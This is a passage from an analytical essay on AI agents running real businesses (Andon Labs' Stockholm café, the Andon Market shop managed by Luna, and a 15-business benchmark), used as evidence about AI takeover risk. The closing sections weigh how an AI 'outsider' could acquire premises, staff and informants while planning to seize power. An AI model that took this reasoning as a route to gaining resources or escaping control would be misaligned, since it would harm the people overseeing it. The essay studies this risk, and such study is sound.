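Andon Labs also has a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, which an agent called Luna manages. Luna started with $100,000, according to a podcast's summary, *World's first AI store manager*. The shop has not done noticeably better than the café. Slashdot relays that a reporter for the local news site SFGate visited and found no customers and a business losing money fast.

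*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a lateness policy but forgot it, and acted only after a reminder. The shop had both the worker's record and the policy, so the agent lacked neither local knowledge nor authority. As with Mona's duplicate orders, it had lost track of information it already had.

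Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reportedly ran the café at first, and GPT-5.5 both now have stronger successors. Andon Labs tested three of these on online businesses that needed hardly any local knowledge. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. They could advertise but not approach strangers directly.

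All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost about $2,700. Claude's businesses made 11 of the sales and lost about $200 each on average. GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses sold nothing but lost the least, about $89 each, because it spent so little. The test was harsh, since few human founders would show a profit after 77 hours either. Still, the results make it less likely that the café's main problem was ignorance of Stockholm, because agents that didn't have to run a kitchen or understand a particular street also struggled to find customers.

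### From a café to a contest for power

Mona's baristas had less reason to mislead it than an outsider's informants would have in a struggle for power. Their wages did not depend on what they told it, and they had no rival employer to please, so their bias, in the economists' sense, was close to zero. The café therefore cannot show whether an agent would notice that an informant was lying. Reporters who set out to fool the vending machine agent succeeded, which suggests that an agent might not notice, but that was an earlier and simpler system.

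The café also doesn't test Lee's warning about strange questions, since nobody becomes suspicious when a manager asks how many eggs are left. Mona had no opponents who would have gained by sharing information with each other.

Mona also didn't have to take its position, because Andon Labs gave it the job and could have removed it at any time. Within those limits, Mona had a little power, deciding what two people did at work and how to spend a budget. It was able to keep doing this for months, despite making mistakes every week, because the company covered its losses and the baristas corrected it instead of taking advantage.

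The agent's work setting up the café is better evidence of what an outsider could do in a strange city. It started with a lease and some money, found out which permits it needed, got them, connected the power and hired people it would never meet. It ran on a model that others have since surpassed. The models in the county tests had no way to do any of this. An outsider that wanted an office, a warehouse and a few employees could probably get them in the same way. It would need a company or a person to sign for it, and each step would leave a record with a landlord or an official, something Andon Labs had no reason to avoid.

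The egg purchase suggests a risk in relying on knowledge acquired only when needed. Mona bought eggs that the staff could not cook, although a message to them would have got an honest answer. In a café, such a mistake does little harm. An actor that overlooks an equally simple fact while planning to seize power may get no chance to correct the mistake, even if its informants would have willingly told it that fact.
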